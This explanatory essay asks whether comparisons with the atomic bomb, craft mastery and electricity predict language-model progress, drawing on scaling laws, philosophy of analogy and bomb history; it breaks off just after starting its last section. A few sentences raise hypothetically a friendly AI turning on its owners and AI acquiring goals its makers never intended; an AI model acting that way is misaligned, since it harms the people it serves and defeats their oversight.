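# Comparing language models to atomic weapons, master craftsmanship and earlier general-purpose technologies: what the analogies predict and where they fail

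## What is being compared, and what is each comparison meant to predict?

Language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, code and, increasingly, actions such as running software or searching the web. There is no settled theory of how quickly they will improve or how soon they will change the economy, so people who need a forecast often reason from an older case that they understand better. Some point to the atomic bomb and expect a sudden jump. Others think of a craftsman, whose skill grows over long training and levels off at mastery, or of steam and electricity, which took decades to spread through the economy. In each analogy, the older case is the source and the language model is the target. People use the source to predict the target's trajectory, which is the path of one measured quantity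 over time, and much confusion arises when they don't state which quantity they mean.

### How language models improve

A language model has millions to over a trillion parameters, which are adjustable numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of setting them. Developers gather text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and remove duplicates and low-quality material. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This stage, called pretraining, can last months for a large commercial model. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and answers in ways people prefer.

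A further stage works by trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method suits any field where a program can check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal proofs, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to reason using rule-based rewards alone, without any human-written examples of reasoning, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the finished model, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company added several thousand worked examples and more rounds of training. One weakness of the method is that code can pass its tests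 and still be wrong. It also helps little where nobody can write a test, for instance in choosing what to research next.

Data and algorithms matter as well as computation, and more data is not always better. Much of the Maltese on the internet is bad machine translation. The language researcher Lonneke van der Plas told the sociologist MacKenzie that a model trained on all the Maltese online is much worse than one trained on a careful selection (*AI's Scale*, 2026).

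Researchers can state the effect of computation most exactly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of widely differing sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as computation, data and model size grew. This regularity is the scaling law. In the form most common today, for computation alone, it reads:

L(C) = E + A · C⁻ᵅ

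- **L** is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Technically it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, means a typical probability of about 14%.
- **C** is the computation spent on training, counted in arithmetic operations.
- **E** is the floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong.
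- **A** sets the size of the error above the floor at a given amount of computation. It depends on the units, the data and the training method.
- **α** (alpha) sets how fast that error shrinks as computation grows.

Alpha is small. Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.05 using a curve without a floor, which means that ten times the computation cuts the error by 11%. Halving the error at that rate takes about a million times the computation. MacKenzie cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the computation behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At fourfold growth, a millionfold increase takes ten years. The ten-year figure is rough because the exponent depends on how one fits the curve. In one set of models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of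 two. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), most improvements in method shift the whole curve without changing the exponent, so a developer reaches the same error with less computation but still faces the same diminishing returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope differs from one range to another.

Trial-and-error training follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens at a ceiling. The curve measures the share of problems solved, which cannot pass 100%, so it must flatten somewhere, and the ceiling is not by itself evidence of the mastery suggested by the craft comparison. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears only well beyond the amount of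 computation that most training runs use. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits about as well as the sigmoid.

By December 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Fable can build any software a person can clearly describe, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's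 original plot. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that progress is still fast and getting harder to measure.

Language models' judgment lags behind their other abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

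### Three sources and their curves

LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI, from autocomplete to aliens. Most concern what AI is or how to regulate it, and only a few predict the pace of change.

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a discontinuity, a jump in a measured quantity. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, so if a quantity had been growing by one unit a year and then gains fifty at once, the discontinuity is fifty years. *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, gives a figure in the thousands of years for the bomb. The same article lists reasons why some people expect something similar from AI: a single insight can transform software, a new algorithm needs no new factories, intelligence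 may rest on a few simple ingredients, and AI systems could help build better AI systems, which then help more (recursive self-improvement). These arguments are about software and don't depend on what happened with the bomb. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, also by AI Impacts, makes much the same point. It says that the bomb was extremely abrupt and that AI may resemble it in important ways, but that neither makes an abrupt jump in AI much more likely.

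People also use the bomb comparison to make a different argument. In LawAI's collection, nuclear weapons represent a strategic asset, and the related policy questions are about races between states and the spread of the technology. Somebody who calls AI "the new atomic bomb" may mean that it will arrive suddenly, or that governments will fight to keep it from one another. The second claim could be true even of a technology that improves slowly.

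Craft skill suggests a gentler curve. An apprentice improves quickly at first, then more slowly, and after years reaches a level that further practice hardly raises. By analogy, a language model that learns by imitating human writing should approach the level of the best human writers and stay near it. Trial-and-error training weakens that argument, because a program that checks proofs can accept a correct one even if no human could have found it. The craft comparison also involves tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully write down and others pick up by working beside them. A potter can publish a glaze recipe and still be the only person in town who can make it come out right. If training a language model depends on such knowledge, a newcomer will not be able to copy the leaders from published papers alone.

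The comparison with steam and electricity focuses on how people adopt a technology, which economists call diffusion, rather than on the technology itself. Both are general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions where they are used. Factory owners who bought electric motors still had buildings laid out for steam, and the large gains came only with new buildings and new ways of working. If AI follows this pattern, it may be as capable as its makers think and still take decades to change how most people work.

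### Four trajectories

Each comparison is about a different mix of factors, and at least four need to be considered separately: how capable the models are, what a given capability costs, how widely people use it, and who can build it.

Even capability alone can look smooth or sudden depending on the measure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that a scaling law fitted to much smaller training runs predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, at about the 10th percentile of human test-takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, at about the 90th. Measured by loss, GPT-4 continued an expected trend, but the change in percentile looks more like the sudden jump associated with the atomic bomb. The time horizon has a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems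 on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Cost can fall while capability rises, as it did in November 2026 with Fable 5.2, which is stronger than Fable 5.1, considerably cheaper and up to 30% faster. It costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, puts the release in the middle of a price war. But the best model can stay expensive for years while last year's level of skill becomes cheap, and that level may be enough for much everyday work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

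Willison's own experience is a small example of how adoption can lag behind a tool's release. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Willison found it too unreliable for daily work until a better model arrived that November. He spent December trying it out and was ready to rely on it by January. Use can also stop even though a model's capability hasn't changed. In June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government placed it under export controls that in effect banned it, and Willison did not regain access until July 1.

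Being able to use a language model does not mean being able to build one. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, without knowing how to train a similar model. Van Duijn and colleagues note that commercial developers seldom publish every element of their training, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation and data. A few projects, such as OLMo, publish everything. Developers can also catch up using far fewer resources than their rivals, as DeepSeek did with a successful model in early 2025.

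The table sets out what each comparison predicts for each trajectory. A blank means that it predicts nothing.

| Trajectory | Atomic bomb | Craft mastery | Steam and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A jump worth many years of earlier progress | Quick early gains, then slower ones, levelling off near the best human practitioners | Gradual improvement over decades |
| Cost of a given capability | | | A long, steady fall |
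| Adoption | | | Slow, as firms reorganise around the technology |
| Ability to build | Confined to a few states by secrecy and heavy industry | Passed on slowly, from person to person | |

Most of the blanks are in the rows for cost and adoption, so the bomb and electricity analogies conflict less than their advocates tend to assume. If models improve sharply in a single year and offices need twenty more to make use of them, both analogies are right, the bomb about capability and electricity about adoption. They do conflict over capability, because the same measure cannot both jump and improve gradually over the same years.

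A forecaster can use many past cases instead of one. A reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar to the present one, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If two technologies in a list of twenty made a sudden jump, the base rate of jumps is 10%. A list of only weapons, or only software, could give a quite different rate, so the forecaster first has to decide which list a language model belongs on.

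## When does an argument from analogy support a forecast?

A forecaster who has no list of past cases, or who distrusts every available list, can still argue from a single case. The argument is that the known case (the source) shares some features with the case in question (the target) and has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the earth does, that they turn on their axes and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. His observations were correct, but no inhabitants have been found.

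Arguments from analogy have produced some of the best guesses in science and some of the worst. The philosopher John Norton lists several of the bad ones in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Lines on Mars looked like canals, so some astronomers concluded that they were canals. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, so scientists took it for a substance that nothing could create or destroy. Sound travels through air and water waves through water, so physicists supposed that light needed a medium too. Norton points out that general warnings about weak analogies would not have helped these people, because the analogies looked strong given what they knew at the time.

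Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy supports a forecast either. The philosopher Achinstein noticed that if swan A is the same colour as swan B, and B is the same colour as C, then A is the same colour as C, and that the same rule holds for lines of the same length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody concludes from this similarity that lines of the same length do too.

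### What has to connect the two cases

In 1966 Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set analogies out in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Each row shows a similarity or a difference between them. Each column shows how the features of one case depend on one another, usually as cause and effect. Hesse's example was sound and light. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) describes loudness as corresponding to brightness and pitch to colour, with causal relations among the properties in each column.

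Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. The source and target must have some similarities that people can observe without a theory. The source's properties must be causally related, with no strong reason to deny that the same relations hold in the target. And the target must not lack any essential property of the source. The fluid theory of heat failed the third condition once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

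Hesse's conditions exclude some good arguments, such as one Benjamin Franklin made in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crackle and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, and Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too, writing "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this thirteenth one, only that they occurred together.

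Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, loosened the conditions in 2010 and reduced them to two. The arguer must state a link, within the source, between the shared features and the predicted one. This link can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. There must also be no known difference that would break the link in the target. Suppose someone knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would test the guess by checking whether anything the proof about rectangles relies on is missing in three dimensions, rather than by judging how much a box looks like a rectangle.

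A closer resemblance can make an argument weaker. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars today is bitterly cold, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

Norton thinks that no general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones and that each inference depends on particular facts. For example, in 1610 Galileo saw bright points appear on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and then grow and merge with it. Mountain tops on earth catch the morning sun in the same way, and Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains. Norton thinks the conclusion was justified because straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on the moon, and that the resemblance to the earth was only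 a convenient way of putting it. A head turning in lantern light would have served as well as the earth, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule and accepts this account of Galileo, but objects that researchers often don't know the underlying fact when they start, and use the analogy to look for it. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that the sharp lines in hydrogen's light might resemble the notes of a tuning fork. They had no independent evidence for this, but the analogy led them to look for frequencies in whole-number ratios. The approach failed, though Bartha thinks it was reasonable to try.

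This disagreement matters less for forecasting than for science in general. Bartha asks which conjectures are worth exploring, and for that purpose a stated link with no known obstacle may be enough. A forecaster has to estimate how likely something is, and often when it will happen, so they need something closer to Norton's standard, which is evidence that the target itself works in the relevant way.

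### The bomb in two columns

Hesse's layout can test the argument that the atomic bomb came suddenly, so AI will too.

| | Atomic bomb | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | A few organisations with very large budgets built it | A few organisations with very large budgets build the strongest ones |
| Shared | Governments saw it as a strategic asset and feared that a rival would get it first | The same |
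| Shared | Some of the scientists involved warned of catastrophe | The same |
| Different | A nuclear chain reaction can release millions of times more energy per kilogram than a chemical explosive | No established counterpart |
| Different | Below a certain mass of material, there is no nuclear explosion | Smaller models work, only less well |
| Predicted | Explosive power jumped by thousands of years' worth of earlier progress | Capability will jump |

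We can test the argument by asking what caused the jump in the last row of the bomb's column. The budget and the fear of a rival help explain why the United States had a bomb as early as 1945, but not why it was so much more powerful than earlier bombs, since no budget could have got that much energy out of TNT. The chain reaction explains the difference in power, and it is in one of the rows where the two cases differ. The jump therefore came from a feature with no established counterpart in AI, rather than from the features AI shares with the bomb. The argument fails both of Bartha's requirements, and adding more shared rows, about secrecy or famous physicists, would not fix it.

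Someone who believes in the comparison can try to supply the missing cause, usually recursive self-improvement, which looks a little like one splitting atom setting off others. The forecast then depends on whether each round of improvement in AI leads to a larger one or a smaller one. That has to be settled by evidence from AI research, and whichever way the evidence points, the comparison with the bomb adds no support to the forecast. This removes one reason for expecting a jump in AI, but it doesn't make a jump unlikely.

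The electricity comparison does better on the same test because its advocates can name the link, the time firms need to reorganise around a new technology. A critic could point out that people can use a language model on computers they already own, a difference that may or may not be enough to break the link. Evidence about firms can help settle this. The craft comparison also has a stated link, learning by imitation, but trial-and-error training is a known difference that may break it.

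### How analogies sway judgement

People seldom compare two cases systematically before they accept an analogy. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, the psychologists Spellman and Holyoak (1992) divide the process into steps. A person recalls a past case, matches its parts to the new situation, draws a conclusion and, ideally, checks it. They explain that surface features strongly affect which case comes to mind, even when those features have nothing to do with the outcome. People are better at looking for causes once they have a case in front of them.

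*Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981) reports the classic experiments on irrelevant cues. In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In the third, 42 political science students recommended a response to an imaginary international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to historical events influenced their advice. The samples were small, but the coaches were judging players, which was part of their job.

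Even people who accept the same analogy can read it differently. In the argument that led up to the Gulf War of 1991, supporters of war compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, and opponents compared the Gulf with Vietnam. In the two days after the fighting started, Spellman and Holyoak asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that the Hitler comparison was right and to say who then corresponded to President George Bush and to the United States. They analysed the 42 students who knew the basic history and whose answers fitted the comparison they wanted to make:

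| | The United States of 1991 is the wartime United States | The United States of 1991 is Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush is Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush is Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Most students kept each leader with the right country, but they settled on two different versions of the war. In one, Bush led a country that joined late and supplied most of the arms. In the other, he led a country that had stood up to Hitler early.

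The bomb comparison has the same ambiguity. Today's language models could correspond to the bomb of 1945, in which case the jump has already happened, or to the first experimental reactor, in which case it is still to come. "AI is like the atomic bomb" fits both versions, but a government planning for the next five years would act very differently on each.

Metaphors can affect opinions about policy too. In its review of AI metaphors, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recounts a 2011 study in which the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky described crime to some people as a beast and to others as a virus. Most people in both groups supported law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

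None of these experiments asked people to predict a real event. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four studies that did. In the first two, one group read that the Versailles Treaty of 1919 had helped cause the Second World War by being too harsh on Germany, and the other that the Munich Agreement of 1938 had done so by being too soft. Then, in what they took to be a separate study, participants read an invented newspaper article that described the United States as either uncompromising or conciliatory in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Finally, they gave percentages to three things that Iran might do within five years, which the researchers turned into a score from −100 (most pessimistic) to 100 (most hopeful).

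If the lessons carried over, people who had read about Munich should be more pessimistic about a conciliatory policy, and people who had read about Versailles more pessimistic about an uncompromising one. Among 132 students in Belgium, the groups whose article matched their lesson averaged about −12 and the other groups about 0. In an exact repeat of the design with 392 British adults, both averages were about 14.

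The last two studies used Italy's role in the fight against Islamic State and the Catalan referendum. Across all four studies, reading a matching lesson lowered expectations by 0.08 standard deviations, or about 3 points on the 200-point scale used in the Iran studies. Among people whose knowledge of the current event was one standard deviation below the mean, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 10 points. Between 4% and 44% of participants in each study roughly guessed its purpose, but accounting for this did not change the results.

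An average effect of 3 points is little evidence that a vivid comparison overrides people's judgement. The larger effect among less informed people is more worrying for AI, since few people know much about how language models improve. But these participants read one short text about foreign policy, and we would be arguing from analogy again if we assumed that years of headlines about AI and the atomic bomb have the same effect.

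### Choosing among 55 analogies

A comparison can also mislead because of how someone chose it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected the 55 analogies in LawAI's review and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. The list includes electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine, but not a craftsman. Several entries conflict, describing AI as enhancing labour and as replacing it, or as a trick and as a god. Each analogy draws attention to some questions and away from others. Calling AI a product, for example, suggests that existing product safety rules cover it, but those rules don't address risks that arise while a developer is still building the system.

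There are so many possible analogies for AI that a speaker can start from a conclusion and pick an analogy that fits it. Someone who wants to warn that a friendly AI system could turn on its owners might compare it to a chimpanzee raised in a human home. But golden retrievers are also raised in human homes, and the comparison gives no reason to choose the chimpanzee over the dog. People who fear that AI systems will acquire goals their makers never intended often cite evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making that their aim in life. They could as easily cite how one person learns over a lifetime, which might suggest a different conclusion.

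A more serious objection is that the analogy takes the place of an explicit model. "Like a chimpanzee" suggests strength, temper and sudden violence without explaining how an AI system would come to have any of these traits. "Like the atomic bomb" suggests a sharp break in history without stating which quantity will jump, how far or why. People also tend to raise this objection when they reject a comparison's conclusion and overlook it when they agree.

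Defenders of analogies reply that a comparison usually makes one narrow point and should be judged on that point alone. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the comparison isn't wrong just because strings can tie things and fields can't. On this view, the chimpanzee shows only that an animal can behave well when young and still be dangerous later. That is a fair defence of the narrow point, but it gives up the forecast, because showing that something can happen doesn't establish how likely it is.

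A second reply is that forecasters cannot avoid analogies. Extending a current trend also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and the assumption may be harder to notice than in a claim such as "it's like electricity". This reply has some merit, especially where no detailed model exists. But a trend forecast specifies a measured quantity and a rate, so next year's figure can show that it was wrong. The electricity analogy can be tested this way only after someone adds a quantity and a rate.

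The most useful reply is to put a rival analogy next to the first and explain where AI falls between them. The chimpanzee and the golden retriever make a good pair because people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs, but not chimpanzees, to live with humans. The disagreement is then about how far developers shape a model's behaviour when they choose what to reward and which version to release, and researchers can study that. Maas similarly recommends asking which features a metaphor highlights, which it hides and what other metaphors people could have used.

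An analogy can also change the technology it describes, which gives forecasters another reason for care. In the early 1950s, official Soviet campaigns denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists came to see computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that might think. According to Maas, this turned research away from human-like AI, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term until 1987. The United States, by contrast, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think". A government that believes AI is the new atomic bomb may likewise fund and guard it as it would a nuclear weapon.

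### Which uses survive

Analogies work well as illustrations. A speaker can explain that a technology may exist for years before most firms profit from it just by mentioning electric motors in factories built for steam. The danger is that listeners will infer more than the speaker meant. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* explains that once people have matched two cases, they carry over to the second whatever else is connected to the shared structure in the first. A speaker can limit this by saying where the likeness ends.

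Analogies are also a good source of hypotheses, provided that somebody then tests them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability or only that it deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it. Similarly, the comparison with atomic weapons could lead AI researchers to look for thresholds beyond which a small increase in computation has a very large effect, and the comparison with craftsmanship could lead them to check whether progress slows as models approach the best human practitioners.

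A single past case can prove only that the kind of thing that happened is possible. The atomic bomb disproves the claim that technologies never improve suddenly, but it doesn't show that language models can, because the bomb's sudden improvement came from the physics of the nucleus. A forecaster who thinks a sudden jump in AI is possible needs a reason specific to AI.

Prediction is the most demanding use, and engineering has examples where it works. Hot gas flowing through a cooler pipe loses momentum to the walls through friction, and also loses heat to them. The nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds proposed that both losses happen in the same way. Engineers now write this as an equation:

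f / 8 = St

- **f** is the friction factor, which measures how much momentum the gas loses.
- **St** is the Stanton number, which measures how fast heat passes to the walls.

Both are numbers without units. If f is 0.02, the predicted Stanton number is 0.0025. The prediction is useful because an engineer can work out the friction fairly easily from the pressure drop along the pipe, while heat transfer is much harder to measure. Norton reports that the analogy is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Researchers established those limits by measuring, not from general rules about similarity.

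Bartha adapts a more everyday example from computer science. Suppose a used car's value depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Then anyone who knows one car's price knows the price of every car that matches it on all six, even without knowing the formula. A forecast that AI will improve as suddenly as the bomb, or spread as slowly as electricity, would need a similar list for technologies, and nobody has one. Without it, a forecaster can't tell whether AI and the older technology match on the factors that matter, however much else they have in common.

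## How sudden was the atomic bomb?

The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb starts from 1945, when explosives became thousands of times more powerful, weight for weight, in a single step. The cost of an explosion of a given size changed far less, and the United States needed several more years to turn the new weapon into a large military force.

### Eleven doublings at once

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it, so TNT scores 1. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* collects scores from gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, to hexanitrobenzene, the strongest it lists from before the atomic bomb. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tons and exploded with the force of roughly 21,000 tons of TNT, for a score of about 4,500.

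Grace (2015), a co-founder of AI Impacts, describes the same history in tree stumps. With a fixed weight of explosive, people could blow up one stump in the year 800, just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand in the 1940s. The improvement over the best earlier explosive, rather than over TNT, was therefore a little under 3,000-fold.

Turning that into years of progress takes an assumption about what normal progress looks like. AI Impacts treats it as exponential, meaning that explosive power grows by the same factor in every period of the same length. The sum is easiest in doublings:

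- Going from one stump to just over three is less than two doublings, and it took about 1,100 years. Each doubling therefore took more than 550 years.
- Going from there to nine thousand is more than eleven doublings, since eleven give a factor of 2,048.
- Eleven doublings at 550 years each come to 6,050 years.

The rounding makes this figure too low. Grace gives something like 6,000 years, and AI Impacts' fuller case study gives about 7,000.

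A straight-line trend gives a far larger answer. People gained a little over two stumps in 1,100 years, so at that rate the next nine thousand would have taken about four million years. An exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder gives a smaller jump, but AI Impacts still puts it at more than 3,000 years. "Thousands of years" is therefore a safe description, but the specific figure of seven thousand is much less certain.

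The number of years in a discontinuity also depends on how fast the field was moving beforehand. Explosives had barely improved in a millennium, so any large gain would equal many years of earlier progress. METR's time horizon for AI models doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the years before, and at that pace a 3,000-fold gain takes less than four years. If a new model made that gain overnight, the discontinuity would be only about four years, even though the improvement would be as large as the bomb's.

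### What the bomb cost

Grace's *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015) points out that energy per dollar may be a better measure of explosives than energy per kilogram if the goal is to blow things up cheaply. It is also the fairer test of whether technology normally improves in small steps, because some theories of steady progress predict smooth changes in value for money much more strongly than in energy per kilogram.

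AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, are:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| US nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The average is about $20 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project that developed the bomb, divided by the 180,000 tons of explosive power in the first nine bombs. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what his bomb had cost. Sweeney said about $25 million, which is about $335 million in 2014 money. AI Impacts divided that by 20,000 tons.

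That evidence is thin, and the figures for ordinary explosives are not much better. The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing around the end of the First World War, about 25 years too early. It also covers only the explosive, whereas the atomic figures cover a finished weapon, so conventional bombs cost more than the table shows. Haste also raised the average cost of the atomic bomb. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that enriching uranium by several methods in parallel took around half the Manhattan Project's budget, and that other countries' later projects cost much less. AI Impacts had no run of earlier prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost.

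Even so, the figures are good enough to rule out a jump in value for money as large as the jump in power. For the 1946 bomb to have been 3,000 times cheaper per ton than TNT, TNT would have had to cost about $50 million a ton. No plausible error in a hearing transcript or a pilot's memory is that large. The large drop in the bomb's cost, to about $400 a ton, came over the following decades.

Measured by casualties, the atomic bomb did not clearly increase the harm one raid could do, but it increased the harm one aircraft could do several hundredfold. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) put the dead and injured from the conventional raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945 at about 185,000, and estimates for Hiroshima fall in the same range. Almost 300 bombers attacked Tokyo, whereas a single bomber destroyed Hiroshima.

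*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, compares the cost per death of conventional firebombing and atomic bombing. By its rough figures, firebombing cost about $10,000 per person killed. The atomic bombs made during the war were competitive with that even after counting development costs, and by 1950 atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper. Christiano adds that nuclear power, which uses the same physics, does not seem to have been a major discontinuity. Weight matters far more for a bomb, which an aircraft has to carry, than for the fuel in a power station.

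### Why the jump was so large

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy (200 MeV). An exploding molecule of TNT releases about 11 electronvolts. An atom of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, weighs almost the same as a molecule of TNT, so dividing one figure by the other gives roughly the advantage by weight, which is 18 million. The longer calculation agrees:

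Energy per kilogram = atoms per kilogram × energy per fission

- A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms.
- Each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, which is 200 MeV in everyday units.
- A kilogram therefore releases about 8.2 × 10¹³ joules if every atom splits.
- A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.6 × 10⁶ joules.

One kilogram of uranium can release as much energy as about 18,000 tons of TNT, an 18-million-fold advantage by weight. Fat Man's advantage was far smaller because only a little more than a kilogram of its plutonium split, and the whole bomb weighed 4.7 tons.

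No fuel falls between chemical and nuclear fuels in energy per kilogram. In the table of energy sources that Grace reproduces, the highest chemical entry is compressed hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the lowest nuclear entry is the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at more than 580,000. Nuclear reactions release more energy because they rearrange the nucleus, where the forces are vastly stronger than those acting on the electrons that chemical reactions rearrange. AI Impacts attributes the jump to this gap rather than to the chain reaction as such, since older explosives also depended on chain reactions.

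The first product to use a powerful source of energy may be only slightly better than what came before. In Grace's example, jets can push a car much faster than a piston engine can, but the first jet cars to break the speed record broke it only slightly, and later ones kept improving. Grace argues that the first atomic bombs could not have been only slightly more powerful than TNT, because a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of material, called the critical mass.

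That answer is a little too strong. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940) considered a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction from one nucleus to the next. They explained that the uranium would blow itself apart after about a ten-thousandth of a second, before much of it had split, and that the explosion would be no bigger than one from ordinary high explosive. The US Army later fielded a deliberately small nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, a kind of bazooka mounted on a jeep or tripod. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) gives its yield as 20 tons of TNT. Its warhead was so light that it still released hundreds of times as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

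Weak nuclear bombs were therefore physically possible. But fissile material was very scarce in 1945, and a government that had paid for enough to make a bomb had little reason to waste it on a weak one. Physics made a large jump in explosive power possible, and the price of the material probably removed any reason to get there in small steps.

### What a physicist could have known in 1939

A forecaster in early 1939 who extended the trend of one doubling every 550 years or more would have expected explosives to improve by less than 1% by 1945.

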